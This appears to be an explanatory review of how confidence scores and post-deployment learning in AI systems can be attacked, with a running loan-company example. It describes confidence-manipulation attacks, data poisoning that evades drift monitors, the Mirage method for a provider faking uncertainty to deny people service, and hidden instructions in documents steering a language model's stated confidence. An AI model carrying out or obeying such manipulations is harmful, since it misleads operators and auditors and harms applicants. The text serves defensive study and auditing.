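# Reliability Measures and Learning Mechanisms as Security Concerns in Deployed AI Systems

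## What reliability measures and learning mechanisms are, and how they become security problems

A reliability measure is a number that indicates how far people can trust an AI system's output. Many systems provide one. For example, a diagnostic program may print a percentage beside its finding, and a lender's model may attach a score to each loan decision. Many systems also change after release because they learn from users, network traffic or notes they have stored. A learning mechanism is any way that experience after release changes a system's later behaviour. It may work by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs), a memory outside the model, or rules.

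Developers add reliability measures so that a person can take over when a model is unsure, and learning mechanisms so that the model can adapt as conditions change. But if a bank acts on a model's confidence score, anyone who can shift that score has some influence over the bank's decisions. Similarly, spammers supply some of the training data for a spam filter that learns from incoming mail.

### Confidence, uncertainty and calibration

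A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For each input, it returns a predicted category and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that prediction being correct. Uncertainty is the remaining probability, so 80% confidence leaves 20% uncertainty. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes other ways to express uncertainty, including ensembles and conformal prediction. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question, and the spread of their answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single value. For example, a weather model might forecast a maximum between 82 and 88 degrees Fahrenheit, with a guarantee that 95 out of 100 such ranges contain the true figure.

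These numbers are worth little unless they match what happens. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers a model gives at 90% confidence, 90% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted category, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Rudner and Toner illustrate the practical value with eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 30% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, although a classifier would label neither as likely diseased. Calibration is separate from accuracy, however. A model that guesses between two equally likely options and reports 50% every time has perfect calibration and no use.

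With a finite set of test cases, nobody can check the match at every confidence level. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the cases into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The upper bin contains 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 51 (85%) are right. The lower bin contains 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, of which 30 (75%) are right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. If all 100 answers are put in a single bin, average confidence is 83%, accuracy is 81%, and the ECE for the same model falls to 0.02, because the overconfidence in the upper bin and the underconfidence in the lower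 bin partly cancel. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this dependence on the choice of bins among the measure's main weaknesses.

Weighting by bin size can also hide large errors in small bins, which is a particular concern for security. A bin with 1% of the cases and a gap of 50 percentage points adds only 0.005 to the total, but an attacker may need to disturb only a few cases. Maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues also define, is the largest gap in any bin, so it would show such a fault if the bins happened to isolate it.

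Guo and colleagues compared a small network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on a standard set of images in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this gap to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse. A single correction factor, fitted on separate data after training, removed much of the miscalibration on most datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed property of neural networks, and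 developers have to measure each model.

A reliability measure that works in the laboratory may fail in deployment. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that trains on San Francisco's roads and then meets snow in Boston. After such a change in the data, called distribution shift, a calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated. A classifier also has to divide its probability among the categories it was trained on, so if an insect has splattered across an envelope, a postcode reader will still assign its scores to the ten digits. Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee assumes that deployment data come from the same source as the training data. This assumption can fail by chance, as when the weather or location changes, or because an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that violate it.

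### Selective prediction and the lender

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the organisation using it, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best threshold for a given cost of abstaining. If a wrong loan decision costs $1,000, a staff review costs $50, and staff decide correctly, the lender should refer every application on which the model has more than a 5% chance of error.

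A lender's model might judge 1,000 applications and get 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. With a threshold, the model decides 800 of them itself, with 16 errors, and refers the other 200 to staff. The model's verdicts on those 200 include the remaining 44 errors, which staff have a chance to correct. The model's error rate is 2% on the applications it decides and 22% on those it refers.

Two quantities describe such an arrangement, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) defines both for a system that identifies molecules. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, here 2%. A stricter threshold lowers both, so automatic decisions are safer but staff have more work. The reduction in risk can be large. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites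 a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which an image classifier reached 2% error at 60% coverage, where an answer counted as wrong only if the true label was missing from the model's five best guesses.

All of this depends on the score being accurate. If the model reports 97% on applications where it is right only 90% of the time, it will decide cases itself that Chow's rule would send to the lender's staff. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) observes that much of the research on selective prediction either assumes a useful confidence score or focuses on optimising one. A small shift in a score near the threshold can change who decides the case, even if the model's verdict stays the same.

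### How systems learn after release

Periodic retraining changes the model most directly. Developers collect new data, train again and replace the old weights. The data-platform company Snowflake publishes a worked example for its customers that uses synthetic credit applications. In it, a "champion" model serves predictions while a "challenger" trains on data from more recent weeks. Both models then score the same later applications, and the challenger replaces the champion if it performs significantly better.

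Training a neural network only on new data can overwrite what it learned earlier, often suddenly, because its knowledge is spread across the same weights that training adjusts. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first observed it in very small models more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models. To limit it, developers can retrain on all the data, mix old examples in with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small added set. Continual learning is the attempt to update a model repeatedly from new data while keeping what it learned earlier.

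Full retraining is not always an option in factories, where some machines generate too much sensor data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods on five years of Bosch maintenance data from machines of this kind, covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration.

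Frequent updates from user reactions also change the weights, but the cycle is much shorter and the public supplies the training data. Developers convert reactions into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that their company, Cursor, can ship a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its coding model as often as every five hours.

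Stored memory does not change the model's weights. The system writes notes about earlier conversations or tasks, keeps them in a separate database and gives some of them to the model when they seem relevant. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* treats such text files as the only form of continual learning in current agents. That fairly describes how an assistant learns about one user or workplace, but Composer shows that a company can also train the shared weights on all users' reactions.

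Learned rules and filters change the main model least. A spam filter, or a signature that a security tool derives from suspicious traffic, determines what gets through without changing the system behind it. These mechanisms also have the longest history of poisoning, which means placing data, ratings or memories where a system will learn from them, in order to change its later behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to tools that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and to spam classification, in 2008.

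All four mechanisms are in commercial use in 2026. Continual learning in the narrower sense has also reached some industrial products. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a new feature from the machine-vision company MVTec that adapts models to changing production lines. A general-purpose model that safely updates its own weights as it works is still at the research stage. Google's Titans design partly does this. Its small memory module adjusts its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Pathways AI still describes an agent that learns on the job and updates its weights each night as a future development.

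In a more radical experiment, which appeared in November 2026, researchers at six US universities let a model edit its own 27 billion weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

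### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers usually work towards three aims. Integrity means that a system does what its operators intend and that nobody else steers it. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to private or proprietary information can get it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the aim they violate, but they prefer to call confidentiality "privacy" because that word covers both a model's secrets and those of the people in its training data.

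The lender's retraining could threaten integrity. If a fraud ring gets false repayment records into the next batch of training data, the new model learns to classify applications like the ring's as safe, and the lender approves loans it would previously have refused.

An attack on the confidence score can reduce availability. If someone lowers the scores on ordinary applications, the model might refer 600 cases to staff instead of 200, even if every verdict stays the same. Staff who have time for only 200 fall behind, so honest applicants have to wait longer.

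An attacker can breach confidentiality without altering anything. Models often assign higher confidence scores to records from their training data than to new ones. An outsider who can query a hospital's model and see these scores may be able to infer that a particular person's record was in the training data, and therefore that the person was a patient there.

### Attacks and accidents

Vassilev and colleagues define integrity and availability attacks as deliberate interference and exclude ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy from their taxonomy. Unintended changes can do the same damage. For example, a recession can change which borrowers repay their loans, or a well-meant update can undo an earlier correction to a model. Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour, whatever the cause.

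The lender's instruments do not record intent, so rising defaults look much the same on a chart whether the economy has worsened or a fraud ring has corrupted the training data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, separates functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from security monitoring, which checks whether it is safe from attack and misuse, but acknowledges that its categories overlap. The obstacles it lists to functionality monitoring include the difficulty of detecting drift and the shortage of reliable correct answers to check against, both of which also hinder a security team looking for poisoned data.

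Attackers can also avoid the signals that an accident would produce. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), criminals may make fraudulent transactions resemble legitimate ones. A monitor that checks only inputs then detects nothing unusual, even though the model's decisions have become wrong. Attackers can also exploit delays in labeling to poison the training data. If it takes months to learn which transactions were fraudulent, false data can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices, and reviewers would use the same corrupted labels to check the model.

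*Online AutoML* (2026) tested this on models for networks of connected devices, using a standard drift detector. When the experimenters flipped labels in the training data, none of the detector's alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. When they added noise instead, the overlap was slight. In one setting, one of 24 alarms on a model without a defence coincided with a poisoned sample. The comparison matched alarms to poisoned samples, so it does not show whether an alarm might come later, as damage accumulates. The results still give little support for relying on a drift detector alone.

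Operators therefore have to monitor for harmful change before anyone knows its cause. Their first steps are similar in either case. They stop the system from learning from the suspect material and, if necessary, carry out a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the model, memory or rules. Finding the cause takes longer and depends on provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have written it.

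## Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model err. Most research on such examples concerns wrong answers, such as an image classifier mistaking a dog for a cat. Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that changes a model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers. On the altered inputs, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

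### How the 2021 attack works

A system that answers only above a threshold needs its confidence score to put cases in the right order. Galil and El-Yaniv write the score for an input x as κ(x). An ideal score satisfies, for any two inputs,

κ(x₁) ≤ κ(x₂) exactly when P(error on x₂) ≤ P(error on x₁).

In words, higher confidence always goes with a lower chance of error. The most harmful attack reverses the second inequality, so that higher confidence goes with a higher chance of error. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be probabilities.

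A classifier divides inputs into regions, one for each category. Its confidence is usually low near the boundary of a region and higher further inside. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images deeper into the wrong region. If a change would alter the answer, the attack uses a smaller one. An ordinary adversarial attack has to push the input across the boundary, whereas this one does some damage as soon as the model is more confident in one wrong answer than in one right answer. It can therefore work with much smaller changes.

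The attacker must be able to alter inputs before they reach the model and must know which of the model's answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that needing to know the right answers makes large-scale attacks difficult, although an attacker could use another accurate model's answers instead. Someone who wanted to ruin a loan company could do so without this knowledge, by raising the model's confidence in all approvals and lowering its confidence in all refusals.

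The experiments covered white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, and black-box attackers, who can only query the model for its predicted labels and have to work out the changes on substitute networks.

### The effect on the risk-coverage curve

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and plotted selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, this risk-coverage curve starts near zero, where the model answers only the cases it is most confident about, and rises to the overall error rate at full coverage. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages.

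For the EfficientNetB0 network, the average was 6.9% before the attack. It rose to 30.1% under the strongest black-box attack and 55.3% under the strongest white-box attack, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. The white-box figure is close to the maximum of 55.8% for a model with this accuracy. The maximum occurs when the model is more confident in every wrong answer than in any correct one. With error rate e, selective risk is then 100% up to coverage e and e/c at any higher coverage c, so the average is e − e ln e.

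A user who asked the attacked model for only its most confident 20% of predictions would therefore have received almost entirely errors. Galil and El-Yaniv make a weaker claim in their introduction, that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, but their caption to the curve gives the stronger reading, and the measured area supports it.

The strongest white-box attack could change each brightness value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, where an ordinary image file has steps of about 0.004. Even a limit of 0.0005 raised EfficientNetB0's average selective risk to 29.2% in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change that small, so the attacker would need access to the values after the software had decoded the file. The black-box attacks needed a higher limit to do comparable damage.

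The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a model designed for selective prediction that learns during training which cases to reject. One version answered 77.8% of a set of small test images with an error rate of 0.67%, which the attack raised to 8.29%. Attacking the part of the network that decides which cases to reject raised the error rate slightly less (to 7.72%) than attacking the ordinary output probabilities.

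### The lender under attack

Galil and El-Yaniv use a loan company to illustrate the motive for such an attack, but ran no experiments on loan data. An applicant cannot adjust an income or a repayment history as freely as an attacker adjusts pixels, and a lender can check both against documents. Their percentages therefore do not carry over to lending, although the arithmetic of a reversed ranking does.

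Suppose an attacker moves all 60 of the model's errors into the lender's 800 automatic decisions and moves 44 correct verdicts into the 200 referrals. A wrong decision still costs $1,000, and a review by staff, who decide correctly, still costs $50.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 800 automatic decisions | 16 (2%) | 60 (7.5%) |
| Model errors in 200 referrals | 44 (22%) | 0 |
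| Overall accuracy of the model | 94% | 94% |
| Cost of errors and reviews | $26,000 | $70,000 |

The same model would have cost the lender $60,000 without any referrals. The attack has made the safeguard worse than having none, because staff now spend $10,000 checking verdicts that were already correct.

Tracking accuracy or counting referrals does not reveal the attack. The error rate among automatic decisions rises, but the lender learns of it only when borrowers default. A quicker sign is the share of referred verdicts that staff overturn, which drops from 22% to zero. But managers could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the model, and a patient attacker could leave a few errors among the referrals to keep the share plausible.

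Monitoring calibration as well would help, but it gives attackers another target. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that organisations may withdraw a model when its calibration figures look abnormal. An attacker can therefore get a working model withdrawn by deliberately disrupting those figures.

### Four attacks on calibration

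Galil and El-Yaniv focused mainly on the order of the confidence scores. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured how well the scores match accuracy, mostly using expected calibration error (ECE). They attacked two types of image classifier, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and required every predicted label to stay the same.

The underconfidence attack lowers the model's confidence score on every input, and the overconfidence attack raises it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the score on right answers and raises it on wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's earlier attack did. The random confidence attack pushes the model towards a randomly chosen score for each input, so the scores look reasonable but mean very little. The table gives the black-box results for the convolutional network, ResNet-50, which was 88.1% accurate on the general images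 and 97.2% accurate on German traffic signs.

| Attack | ECE, general images | Average confidence | ECE, traffic signs | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.019 | 98.0% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.396 | 59.1% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.029 | 99.8% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.419 | 59.7% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.399 | 59.9% |

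Obadinma and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the calibration error that the maximum miscalibration attack can cause. With K categories, the confidence in a predicted label cannot fall below 1/K. If the model's accuracy is q, right answers contribute at most q(1 − 1/K) to the error and wrong answers at most 1 − q, so the limit is 1 − q/K. For the general images, with 100 categories, the limit is 0.99. The attack reached only 0.606 because the experimenters capped the number of steps. For the lender's model, which chooses between two verdicts, the limit would be 0.53.

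The overconfidence attack would be serious for the lender, even though it looks almost harmless when measured by ECE. A model that is right 97% of the time is overconfident by only about 3 percentage points when its average confidence is 99.8%, and the attack even improved the vision transformer's calibration on general images, lowering its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. If all the lender's scores rose above the threshold, no application would reach staff and all 60 errors would go through, but the ECE would be only about 0.06. The underconfidence attack has the opposite effect and would overwhelm the staff with referrals.

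Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. Starting from images on which the transformer was about 90% confident, the attack needed an average of 20 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 884 to raise it by 10. These black-box attacks read the confidence score after each query, so a provider would hinder them if it stopped returning scores. That change would not hinder Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, which needed only the label.

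Tools that detect ordinary adversarial examples often missed these attacks. On the general images, SpectralDefense's detection accuracy was 98% for a standard black-box attack, 65.5% for the maximum miscalibration attack and 50.5% for the overconfidence attack, which is close to guessing. But when the attacker had full knowledge of the traffic-sign model, its accuracy for the maximum miscalibration attack was 99.9%.

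### Ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

Some systems estimate confidence by comparing several outputs, either from an ensemble of models or from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one model several times with random parts switched off. An attacker then has to shift many outputs together, which ought to be harder than shifting a single score.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles helped against small changes but much less against larger ones. In white-box tests with changes of at most 0.0005, average selective risk rose to 26.9% for a single ResNet50 and to 15.5% for an ensemble of five. With changes of up to 0.005, the figures were 55.5% and 52.3%. Dropout gave some protection against black-box attacks, but adding more runs made little difference.

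Ledda, Angioni and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion about ensembles in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, calling them the least robust method they tried. Their attacker aims only to change the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the answer is right, so the attack needs no true labels. They class attacks that lower uncertainty as threats to integrity and attacks that raise it as threats to availability, but they tested only the first kind. After their attacks on small images, the disagreement within a five-network ensemble was about a hundredth of what remained in a network trained with dropout.

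The two findings are easier to reconcile than they appear because the experiments differed. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and allowed changes to the images about six times as large. Ledda and colleagues also measured the amount of uncertainty, which can fall sharply on every image without changing how the images rank. A second experiment, which came closer to testing the ranking, mixed 600 images from familiar categories with 900 from categories absent from the training data. Without an attack, the methods could reject many of the unfamiliar images. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the methods began to reject familiar images first.

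Ledda and colleagues also attacked a model that outlines objects by assigning a category to every pixel. Uncertainty at the edges of objects was hard to remove, and the most effective attack pushed every pixel towards the picture's most common category, usually the background. This also changes the answer, because the model then labels the object as background. A doctor who relied on an uncertainty map to decide which parts of a scan to check would have no warning that anything was missing.

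Attackers can also manipulate a model's uncertainty through its training data. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Zeng and colleagues that poisons the training data to make the model highly confident about unfamiliar inputs the attacker chooses. The attack leaves the original labels in place, so a check for wrong labels would not catch it.

### What adversarial training protects

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that cause wrong answers. Developers attack the model while it trains and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Researchers have disagreed about whether this also protects the model's confidence.

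Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from adversarial training, although their results show some benefit against small changes. When changes were limited to 0.0005, average selective risk under white-box attack was 14.5% for an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 and 29.2% for the ordinary one. At a limit of 0.005, both were above 55%. The researchers used a training method from work on improving image recognition, so this was not the strongest available test of the defence.

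Emde and colleagues found a much larger effect on calibration. On ImageNet, their worst attack with changes of up to two brightness steps raised the calibration error of an ordinary ResNet50 from 3.7% to 47.2%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 9.0% to 13.5%. The adversarially trained model changed far less, but it was worse calibrated before the attack. On a set of small images, its calibration error with no attack (20.7%) was higher than the ordinary model's under the worst attack (18.8%).

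Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer an explanation. They consider a model with two categories and unlimited training data. If the true probability of the first category is z, ordinary training leads the model to report z. Adversarial training leads it to report

α = z − β(2z − 1),

where β is the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's probability. This formula always pulls the score towards 50%. An attacker who wants false confidence then has further to go, and one who wants false doubt has to approach a boundary that the training has made harder to reach. They tested 23 published robust models and report that such training protects uncertainty estimates without a special defence.

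The drawback is that adversarial training makes the model too cautious. The lender automates decisions when the chance of error is below 5%. If an application's verdict is 96% certain and β is 0.05, the adversarially trained model reports 91.4% and refers the case to staff unnecessarily. When Emde and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained ResNet50 to raise its confidence, its calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9%, which suggests that the model had been underconfident.

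The defence can also reduce accuracy. When Obadinma and colleagues defended ResNet-50 in this way, its accuracy on the general images fell from 88% to 79%, although it remained well calibrated before the attack. The maximum miscalibration attack still produced an ECE of 0.431. Three leading robust models had ECEs between 0.21 and 0.25 under the same attack, but they classified only 62% to 69% of images correctly and were poorly calibrated even without an attack.

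Temperature scaling, which uses a single correction factor and works well on clean data, left an ECE of 0.643. Compression scaling, a method introduced in the same paper, gave the best result for ResNet-50 on these images. It lifts low scores into a narrower, higher range after the model has answered, and it reduced the ECE to 0.218 with no loss of accuracy. The method is based on the assumption that an accurate model is usually right, so low scores under attack are misleading. But as described, it keeps the scores in roughly the same order. The lender's 60 errors would still have higher scores than correct verdicts, so a better ECE would not fix the referrals.

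### What certified calibration guarantees

Tests of adversarial training show how a model performs against attacks researchers have tried. Certification aims to bound the effect of every possible input change up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Emde and colleagues extended certification from a model's answers to its calibration.

The method starts with Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and combines the model's answers. The main tests used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Smoothing gives a radius around the input within which the predicted label cannot change, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence. These limits hold with a very high probability that the operator sets in advance.

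From the limits they calculate the worst possible Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence in an answer and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The worst case puts every right answer at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

A right answer whose confidence must lie between 85% and 97% counts as 85% and contributes 0.15², or 0.0225. A wrong answer whose confidence must lie between 60% and 90% counts as 90% and contributes 0.9², or 0.81.

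No such formula exists for the worst ECE, because a small change can move a score into a different bin and alter the averages there. Emde and colleagues treat the choice of bins and scores as one optimisation problem and search for the arrangement with the largest error. The search may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate, and an operator should not treat it as a strict upper bound.

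The guarantees weaken quickly as the permitted change grows. In tests on small images with a radius of 0.05, the best models had 83% to 86% of their answers certified as correct, and the estimated worst calibration error was about 10%. With a radius of 1, only 35% to 38% of answers were certified as correct, and the estimated worst error was 56%. Training the models on attacks against calibration reduced that error to 47%, but brought only marginal gains on ImageNet.

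Even the larger radius is small. It measures the combined size of the change over all 3,072 colour values in one of these images, so a radius of 1 allows each value to shift by between four and five brightness steps. The strongest attacks that Ledda and colleagues used on images of this size could shift every value by eight steps, beyond the certified range. Smoothing also multiplies the computing needed for each decision, and the certificate does not protect against poisoned training data.

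### Language models

These experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used image models. With a language model, software can compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or a user can ask the model to include a confidence figure in its answer.

Computed confidence resembles a classifier's score, so the same approach applies in principle. But text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel brightness can. An attacker has to change whole characters or words, which a reader may notice and which may also change the answer. A confidence figure that the model states is generated text, so anything that influences the model's wording could influence the figure too. An attacker might only need to hide an instruction in a document that the model reads, without calculating tiny changes.

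The damage measured on image models is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could manipulate a language model's confidence. The lender would have the same problem with either kind of model. If wrong answers get higher confidence scores than right ones, a threshold sends the wrong cases to staff, however accurate the model remains overall.

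## A provider that fakes uncertainty to refuse people service

A model's owner can train it to give low confidence scores, whereas an outsider would have to tamper with its inputs or training data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes how a dishonest institution could use such training to turn people away while appearing cautious.

The researchers give the hypothetical example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. If it refused them openly, a regulator might notice the pattern. Instead, it trains its model to report low confidence on them, so its abstention rule sends them into a slow review with burdensome requirements. Some give up, and the regulator sees few refusals. The researchers' experiments show that the method works on real datasets and that a check on accuracy would miss it.

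### How Mirage lowers confidence

Rabanser and colleagues call their training method Mirage. The owner starts with an ordinary, calibrated model and chooses a region, which is a set of inputs with something in common, such as young applicants with low credit scores. The owner then trains the model further, using a different loss inside the region. (A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce.)

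Outside the region: loss = −log f(y | x)

Inside the region: loss = KL( f(· | x) ‖ t )

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the true category y of input x. The loss outside the region is the standard one for classifiers, and it falls as the model becomes more confident in the right category. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target t that the owner has chosen. With C categories, the target is

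t(true category) = ε + (1 − ε)/C

t(each other category) = (1 − ε)/C

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. For a lender with two possible verdicts and ε = 0.2, the target is 60% for the right verdict and 40% for the wrong one.

Accuracy stays high because a classifier picks the category with the highest probability, and the target probabilities keep the right category ahead by ε. A lender that decides automatically only above 95% confidence would refer every applicant for whom the model's confidence was near 60%, but the model would still predict who was likely to repay. When the researchers removed that lead by setting ε to zero on loan data, accuracy in the targeted group fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, a drop that an ordinary accuracy check would reveal.

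They also prove that an owner could do without this training. Someone who can edit a network can add neurons that detect inputs in a chosen region and shift the scores there, without changing any other output. A proof that the model ran correctly therefore doesn't rule out fake uncertainty, because the altered network also runs correctly.

### The effect on five datasets

The researchers tested Mirage on an artificial dataset, two collections of images and two sets of personal records. The loan model predicted repayment, the income model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the face model predicted age. The table shows the target confidence resulting from each ε, and the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin that Mirage targeted.

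| Targeted group | Share of records | Target confidence | Accuracy in group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 60% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income: married, in professional jobs | 8.39% | 55% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Faces: white men | 22.92% | 22% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
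| Objects: willow trees | 1.00% | 19% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Artificial data: part of one category | 5.31% | 43% | 100%, 100% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset, but the model's confidence in its predictions for the targeted groups fell far enough to separate most of their members from everyone else. On the loan data, the overlap between the two groups' confidence scores was 0.12, where 1 would mean identical distributions.

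A milder attack is harder to detect. With ε at 0.8, the target for loan applicants is 90%, and the gap in the targeted bin shrinks from 0.114 to 0.042. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this also makes the attack less useful, because the overlap rises to 0.49 and the owner can no longer separate the group as cleanly. But a lender with a 95% threshold would not need a clean separation, because scores near 90% would send the whole group to review, along with some applicants the lender did not want to delay.

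### How Confidential Guardian checks the scores

Under Mirage, the model is right about the targeted group more often than its confidence scores imply. An auditor could detect this with a calibration test, but the lender may refuse to hand over a valuable model. If the lender runs the test itself, it can report whatever scores it likes.

Confidential Guardian, the researchers' proposed check, gets around this with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic procedure in which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden information is true, without revealing anything else about that information. Here the lender proves that its secret model is calibrated to within an agreed tolerance. The check has four steps:

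1. The lender commits to a model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor cannot see inside, and the lender cannot swap the contents.
2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes. The lender runs the model on each case and proves that the score came from the committed model.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence. For each bin it keeps hidden totals of the cases, their confidence scores and the correct answers.
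4. The lender proves that the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within the tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

An equation stops the lender from changing a hidden value partway through. For each value x, the lender holds a tag M, and the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ, where M = K + Δ·x. A different x would need a different tag, which the lender cannot work out without knowing Δ.

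Testing every bin matters because the attack may not show up in the overall expected calibration error (ECE). Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE between 0.01 and 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the attacked loan and income models would both pass, while the two image models would have failed even before the attack.

Even within a bin, cases of genuine uncertainty can dilute the evidence of faked uncertainty. Suppose a lender's bin around 60% confidence contains 40 applicants about whom the model is genuinely uncertain, and it is right about 24 of them. Mirage adds 20 targeted applicants, and the model is right about 19. Accuracy in the bin is now 43 out of 60, or 72%, which is only 12 points above the stated confidence.

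In the loan experiment, a bin containing only the targeted applicants would have had a gap of about 0.34, roughly three times the gap the researchers measured.

Some of the miscalibration in the experiments must have come from outside the targeted regions. Willows were 1% of the object images, so changing their scores alone could have raised the ECE by at most 0.02, but the ECE actually rose by 0.116. An attacker who avoided this side effect would be harder to catch with an overall measure like ECE.

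### What the proof costs

The researchers ran the proofs for the smaller models on a laptop that handled both the lender's and the auditor's side. Each case took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication for the loan model, and 0.73 seconds and 4.84 megabytes for the income model. The 9,000 cases in the loan reference set would therefore take about an hour and 25 gigabytes, which is practical for an occasional audit.

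Larger models require more time and data. For the face model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, or 18 days and about 6 terabytes for all 4,741 reference images. They suggest spreading the work over several machines or using a smaller reference set, but a smaller set would contain fewer members of any targeted group.

A passing audit also doesn't cover a model that the lender swaps in afterwards. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The provider publishes the commitment from the audit and then, with every decision, gives the customer a proof that the result came from the audited model.

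### Who chooses the reference data

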